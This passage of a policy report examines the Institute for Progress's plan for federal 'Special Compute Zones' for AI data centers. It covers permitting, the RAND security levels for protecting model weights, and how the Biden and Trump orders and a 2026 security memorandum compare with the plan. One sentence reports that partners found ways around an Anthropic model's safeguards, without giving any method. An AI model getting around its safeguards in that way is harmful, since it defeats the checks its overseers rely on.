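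An ordinary review is now a better option than it was when the Playbook came out. A waiver under the DPA could save more time, but no court has confirmed that it would be lawful. Until one did, lenders would have to allow for the risk that a judge would halt construction, so the waiver would add to the cost of uncertainty.

### Lawsuits and local consent

Datta blames much of the delay in American construction on the threat of lawsuits, which leads agencies to write longer reviews that can survive a challenge. His example is Cardinal-Hickory Creek, a Midwestern transmission line whose public approval process began in 2014. The first approvals came in 2019 and 2020, and litigation helped delay completion until 2024. Fear of lawsuits may also have lengthened the roughly five years before the first approvals, but the dates alone can't show by how much.

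Faster reviews could lead to more defeats in court. Legal Planet's *Trump's Self-Defeating NEPA "Reforms"* (2025) argues that agencies with less time and less public input will make more mistakes, and that judges will then order them to start again. Fist and Datta also point out that the first Trump administration lost many cases because it rushed changes to regulations. The Seven County ruling, issued ten days after the Legal Planet article, has made such defeats less likely.

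The AI Now Institute's *Oppose State "Special Economic Zones"* argues that these zones lack accountability to the community and rarely benefit residents. The paper is about state zones that offer tax breaks, so its criticism of tax breaks doesn't apply to the IFP plan, but its criticism about accountability does, since the plan favors federal land partly because local control is weak there.

Fist and Datta reply that a categorical exclusion removes only NEPA's procedures. The Clean Water Act, other limits on pollution, and nuclear regulation still apply. This is a reasonable answer to worries about pollution, but it doesn't help neighbors who want a say in whether the cluster is built, because the NEPA review is often their main chance to comment.

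### What the companies would owe in return

In exchange for this help, the Utah company would have to protect its models from foreign governments. Fist and Datta measure protection with a scale that RAND, a research organization, published in 2024. The scale defines each security level (SL) by the attackers it should stop.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Budget for one attack |
|---|---|---|
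| SL1 | Amateurs | Up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | Up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Routine operations by the most capable states | Up to $10 million |
| SL5 | The same states' highest-priority operations | Up to $1 billion |

In Part II, Fist and Datta aim for SL4 in the next generation of clusters, with SL5 to follow, because they consider SL4 ambitious but probably achievable. Even SL4 would require new technology. Amazon runs a cloud for the CIA that is cut off from outside networks, but they doubt that it could train a model across many thousands of accelerators.

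SL4 may not be enough for the cluster in the example. If China made stealing a model trained there a high priority, it could spend a hundred times the attack budget that SL4 is designed to withstand. SL4 would still stop cheaper attacks and force a thief to use scarcer methods.

The company's duties would cover its staff, hardware, networks and suppliers. It would have to follow existing federal standards, including the strictest level of the Pentagon's certification for contractors and the high-security baseline for government cloud services. Fist and Datta call these standards a useful but incomplete starting point and want the government's standards agency to identify the gaps.

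The government would also provide help that a company can't buy. The FBI and intelligence agencies would vet employees with access to sensitive hardware or data. Other specialists would attack the data center in tests (known as red teaming) and help design its networks. Agencies would track shipments of equipment and screen devices for tampering before they entered the building. National laboratories would research better protection for AI chips.

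### Would companies accept the bargain?

Fist and Datta think a market failure leads companies to spend too little on security. The developer pays to protect a model, but the whole country may suffer if it is stolen. A developer that slows down to improve security may also lose its lead to a rival that doesn't. The security standard that Anthropic began applying in May 2025 is consistent with this account, since it did not aim to stop state programs that specifically targeted the company. Linking security to faster construction is meant to keep developers from falling behind when they improve security.

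The Carnegie Endowment estimates that a year's delay at a 100-megawatt data center costs $550 million. If costs rise in proportion, a year's delay at 5 GW would cost $27.5 billion. A zone that saved six months would then be worth nearly $14 billion to the company, or about 9 percent of the $150 billion that a 5 GW site might cost. Neither Part II nor the Playbook estimates the cost of SL4, so it is unclear whether $14 billion would cover it. Security can also take time, and if vetting staff and replacing insecure equipment delayed the cluster by six months, the company would lose all the time the zone had saved.

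A zone also seems unlikely to save six months. Companies have built their largest sites on private land in under two years, usually without the federal land or loans that trigger NEPA review. For them, faster review would mostly remove a delay that the zone itself had introduced. Priority for turbines is more attractive, but a company that has already reserved its turbines doesn't need it. Loans for new reactors would matter more in the 2030s than in the first years of the cluster.

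How the government could enforce security requirements would depend on the kind of help it gave. It can demand early repayment of a loan if the borrower neglects security, and the CHIPS Act, which subsidizes semiconductor factories, already allows it to recover money in this way. If it helped a company get a turbine, it would have much less leverage once the turbine arrived.

The bargain would probably appeal most to companies that are short of money or equipment. The richest developers could refuse it, build on private land and keep the advantage of weaker security. Congress could remove that advantage by requiring SL4 at every large training cluster, but the Playbook covers only steps that the executive branch can take alone.

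## How was the plan received, and how much of it became US policy?

The Playbook relied on executive action, so the White House would decide how much of it became policy. Trump's main order on data centers, signed in July 2025, offered companies federal land and faster environmental reviews, and it dropped a clean power rule that IFP had criticized. But it created no data center czar, and it did not require companies to protect their models from theft, which IFP had wanted to make a condition of the government's help.

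### Supporters and critics

Most of the interest in the plan itself came from people who already worked on technology policy. Fist's short version ran in the *Techno-Industrial Policy Playbook*, a 2025 collection that IFP published with other think tanks. The law and national security publication Lawfare had an IFP technology policy expert on its podcast within hours of the White House releasing its AI Action Plan in July 2025. The invitation suggests that IFP was respected in the field, but the episode was about the government's plan.

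The closest proposal from another group is CNAS's *Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure on DOE Lands* (2025). It urged the Energy Department to keep offering land for data centers, make environmental reviews more predictable, and develop security controls stricter than commercial standards. It also suggested exploring whether national security powers could speed up permits. Because of Fist's post at CNAS, the proposal isn't fully independent support for the plan.

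Critics mostly attacked federal policy as a whole. In the AI Now Institute's *Trump AI Plan Rips the Brakes Out of the Car*, associate director Kate Brennan said that "Big Tech got exactly what it wanted in this action plan" and complained that the public got little consideration. Her criticism fits about half of IFP's proposal, which also called for faster permits and less local control but would have made the companies pay for expensive security in return.

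### Biden's order and the three gaps

On January 14, 2025, six days before he left office, Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14141, *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure*. It required the departments of Defense and Energy to find at least three sites each where companies could lease land for a "frontier" data center, one able to train a model close to the state of the art. The companies were supposed to start building by January 1, 2026, and run at full capacity by the end of 2027. The Interior Department was to look for land for clean power plants and designate at least five geothermal zones.

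The lease terms resembled IFP's bargain. A company would have to follow government standards for cyber, physical and supply chain security, which would also protect model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. It would also have to work with the AI Safety Institute, a federal testing office, to evaluate its models for national security risks, report its investors, and limit the role of any investor the government objected to. The Defense Department had a year to write stricter rules for protecting computing hardware on its sites, with penalties for breaking them. But the lease terms applied only on federal sites, and the departments could omit any they thought didn't serve the national interest.

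The companies would have received less help than IFP wanted. They had to pay market value for the land and cover the cost of environmental reviews and grid upgrades. Agencies with loan programs only had to check whether those programs could be used.

Three weeks later, in the Playbook, the Institute for Progress welcomed the order as a start on its agenda but identified three gaps. Among other things, it argued that Biden had no comprehensive plan to speed up permits and no answer to equipment shortages, especially of gas turbines. The criticism was only partly fair. The White House aimed to issue all construction permits by the end of 2025. It planned a single broad study of data centers' environmental effects that later reviews could reuse, and it gave agencies 120 days to propose new categorical exclusions. The Energy Department could also buy transformers and resell them later, giving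 manufacturers enough steady demand to expand. But none of this helped with gas turbines, and the order didn't use the Defense Production Act to get equipment sooner.

IFP's second objection was that the order required exclusively clean energy. This objection was sound in practice, although the lease terms allowed gas plants that captured at least 90 percent of their carbon dioxide. A company had to match its electricity use hour by hour with new clean generation, and neither new reactors nor large geothermal plants would be ready by 2027. That left mostly solar and wind with a lot of batteries.

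The third gap was security, where IFP considered the requirements too weak to stop the theft of the most important models. That judgment was never tested, because the order left the choice of standards to the government's standards agency, and Trump revoked the order before the Defense Department's rules were due.

### What Trump adopted

In February 2025 the White House asked the public for ideas for an AI action plan. The Institute for Progress (2025) replied on March 15 with 12 recommendations, starting with Special Compute Zones. The submission repeated the Playbook's main requests and added that the Defense Department should build and run a pilot AI cluster at SL4, a security level no AI training data center had reached. The pilot would have shown the government what SL4 costs before it required it of anyone else.

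The White House released the AI Action Plan on July 23, and Trump signed Executive Order 14318 the same day. Iyer (2025), in *Reactions to the Trump Administration's AI Action Plan*, described the Action Plan as a sharp departure from Biden's more safety-focused approach. Infrastructure policy changed less. Like Biden's order, the White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) called for using federal land and for new categorical exclusions. The table compares both presidents' orders with what IFP wanted.

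| | IFP's plan | Biden's order 14141 | Trump's order 14318 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinator | A data center czar | No czar; Defense and Energy run the site program | No czar; several departments share the work |
| Federal land | Zones for clusters of at least 5 GW | At least three sites each from Defense and Energy | Sites for projects that typically add over 100 MW of demand |
| Defense Production Act | Priority orders for turbines and grid equipment; loans | No priority orders; Energy may buy transformers | No mention |
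| NEPA exclusions | Early work on power plants, such as design | AI infrastructure on federal sites | Any qualifying project, on federal land or not |
| Power sources | Gas first, then nuclear and geothermal | New clean power, matched hourly | Gas, coal, nuclear and geothermal |
| Security duties | Protection against state-backed theft | Standards written into leases | None for models |

The biggest difference between Trump's order and IFP's plan is the size of the projects. IFP wanted to concentrate federal help on a few enormous sites, while the order offered faster permits to large data centers in general. Under the White House's *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025), a data center qualifies if it adds more than 100 megawatts of demand, a fiftieth of IFP's target, or if its sponsor commits at least $500 million. The order covers inference as well as training.

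Trump also went further than IFP on environmental review. IFP wanted to let the Energy Department pay for a reactor's design before the NEPA review ended. Under Trump's order, agencies presume that federal funding doesn't trigger NEPA if it covers less than half of a project's cost, as a $4 billion loan toward a $10 billion power plant would. The plant might still need a review for another reason, such as a nuclear license, but the department could in principle pay out the loan sooner.

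Skipping NEPA review this way could conflict with IFP's bargain of government support in return for strict security. The law exempts funding only when the agency lacks substantial control over how the recipient uses the money. Strict security conditions would give the agency more control, which would weaken the case for skipping review, and opponents could argue that the loan needed one after all.

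IFP had suggested using the national security exemption from endangered species rules. Trump's White House chose a milder approach, in which wildlife agencies assess common construction work once for the next ten years instead of separately for each project. The order also told the Environmental Protection Agency to find polluted industrial sites that developers could reuse.

Trump dropped Biden's preference for clean power, as IFP had wanted, but replaced it with a different preference. His order names equipment for gas, coal, nuclear, geothermal and other "dispatchable baseload" sources, and leaves out solar and wind. IFP had asked for an "all of the above" policy, and its March submission suggested putting zones in places with reliable sunshine.

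No one received the powers that IFP proposed for a czar. David Sacks was known as the White House's AI and crypto czar, but order 14318 gives his post no role. The Commerce Department runs the financial support, the White House's environmental council coordinates the exclusions, and a separate permitting council publishes timetables. A company whose problem involves all three must still deal with each of them.

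The administration has directed most of its Defense Production Act money toward fossil fuel and grid projects, which is closer to the loans IFP proposed than to its priority orders. The funding may help manufacturers expand, but it doesn't move a data center ahead of other customers waiting for a turbine.

### Security became voluntary

Order 14318 kept none of Biden's security terms for leases. A project can qualify for help if it "protects national security", and agencies must consider national security when they identify funding. Leases on military bases are also subject to "security and force protection considerations", but force protection means keeping troops and bases safe. The departments could still add their own terms to a lease, but the order doesn't require them to protect model weights.

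The Action Plan dealt with security separately from construction. The White House wanted to keep foreign adversaries' technology out of AI infrastructure and to work with developers on protecting their models. It reserved the strictest protection for data centers used by the military and intelligence agencies, which should resist "the most determined and capable nation-state actors", a standard similar to RAND's SL5. This standard would do little to protect a commercial model trained elsewhere.

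Trump returned to the subject in a memorandum he signed on June 5, 2026, according to CFR's *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) directed defense, energy and intelligence officials to form security partnerships with "willing" AI companies within 120 days. The government could share threat intelligence, help vet staff, stage test attacks and join research that companies can't do alone. IFP's Playbook had recommended nearly all of these measures.

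The memorandum offers companies much of the government support that IFP proposed, but requires nothing from them in return. This may improve security at firms that want help, but their rivals can still refuse the partnership and build faster.

NSPM-11 sets one firm requirement for companies that supply the military: they must not be able to disable or secretly alter an AI system that troops depend on. Under the memorandum, agencies should end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate its policies. The requirement is meant to protect the military from its suppliers and doesn't address foreign theft from those companies. The White House also ordered a plan for high-security government computing facilities, broadly similar to IFP's pilot, but Congress would have to fund their construction.

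The Action Plan also called for technical standards for high-security data centers, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a first draft in July 2026. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026) compares AI data centers with scientific supercomputers, for which NIST already has security guidance. It looks for threats that the older guidance misses and suggests basic solutions.

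IFP had asked NIST for this kind of gap analysis, but Guo and Tomlinson's draft covers only the computing environment and leaves staff, supply chains and the building itself to a separate project. The guidance is voluntary for private companies. It could still become useful if a later government wrote it into leases or loans, because Biden's order had relied on standards that NIST had not yet chosen.

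The federal government can be much tougher on AI companies. In June 2026 it temporarily restricted foreigners' access to Anthropic's newest AI system after partners of the company reported ways around its safeguards, according to the Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026). It used export controls, which apply whether or not a company wants federal land or money.

### Sites, permits and megawatts

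The federal land program has produced a shortlist and some negotiations. The Energy Department named 16 potential sites in April 2025 and later selected four for a first round, according to the Wilson Center. At one of the four, the Savannah River nuclear site in South Carolina, the government chose the contractor Amentum to negotiate a lease for a data center with its own power generation. As of late August 2026, the two sides had not signed a final lease, and the project still needed permits and safety and security reviews. Biden's timetable called for construction on federal sites to start eight months before that.

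An expansion of QTS's campus in Richmond was the first data center to enter FAST-41, a federal program that coordinates permits and publishes their deadlines. The PORTS Technology Campus in Ohio followed. Trump's order also directed the Interior Department to offer land, but the Wilson Center lists no data center sites from that department.

The government has also worked on the public grid, which IFP had hoped to bypass with on-site power. The Energy Department announced about $1.9 billion for upgrades such as replacing old power lines with better ones. Federal energy regulators ordered all six regional grid operators under their authority to justify or change their rules for connecting large customers. Both steps could help data centers on private land, where companies have built their biggest clusters so far.

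As of August 27, 2026, the Wilson Center had found no completed data centers and no delivered megawatts that it could attribute to the Action Plan. Agencies had produced a finished public result for seven of the plan's 103 recommendations, partly carried out 54, and were still working on nine. The other 33 could not be verified from public information. A finished result could be a guidance document, so a recommendation could count as finished without anything being built.

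A year is too short to judge the effect on construction. Even a company that ordered small gas turbines on the day Trump signed would probably still have been waiting for them a year later. Permits are a fairer early test because reviews should get faster before any construction results appear. The audit found no measurable reduction in review times either, but it had little data because only two data centers were in FAST-41.

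### Local opposition

The administration has taken some account of growing local opposition to data centers. In March 2026 it asked Congress to address their effects on nearby communities. According to the Wilson Center, the same proposal would override some state AI laws but leave zoning to the states. The Playbook, by contrast, had raised the possibility of overriding local zoning.

Building on federal land gives neighbors less say, but they still have reasons to object because they share the air and often the grid with the data center. The criteria for awarding sites under Biden's order included a company's plan to keep other customers' electricity bills down, but Trump's order has no such criterion.

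### Did IFP influence the policy?

The timing is consistent with some influence. Part II came out 12 weeks before Biden's order, and IFP's submission arrived four months before Trump's. But Biden's order builds on a national security memorandum dated October 24, 2024, one day after Part II, so the administration was already working on related policy. IFP did not claim credit for the order. The Energy Department named its 16 sites while Biden's order was still in force, so the order may have influenced that list more than the Playbook did.

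The wording of the orders gives little support for a direct link to IFP's plan. The term "Special Compute Zones" appears in neither president's order. Trump's order cites the section of the Atomic Energy Act that IFP had recommended for acquiring land, but as authority for offering sites, and the Energy Department's lawyers would have known the statute without IFP. Neither order cites IFP, but executive orders rarely cite think tanks, so the omission is little evidence either way.

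Other groups made similar proposals. By January 2025 OpenAI was proposing "AI Economic Zones" with faster permits, and in May CNAS argued for using Energy Department land. Trump had his own reasons to favor gas, and he probably would have dropped Biden's clean power rule even if IFP had never mentioned it.

The government adopted the proposals for faster permits, federal land and gas power, which had many supporters. Trump's order contains none of the plan's more distinctive proposals: the czar, the priority orders for turbines, the 5 GW zones and the exchange of federal help for security. This is the strongest evidence against a large influence. IFP may have had more effect on the details of security policy, where the help offered in NSPM-11 closely matches the Playbook's list. But RAND and CNAS had been working on the same problem, and only the officials who drafted the memorandum could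 say whose list they used.
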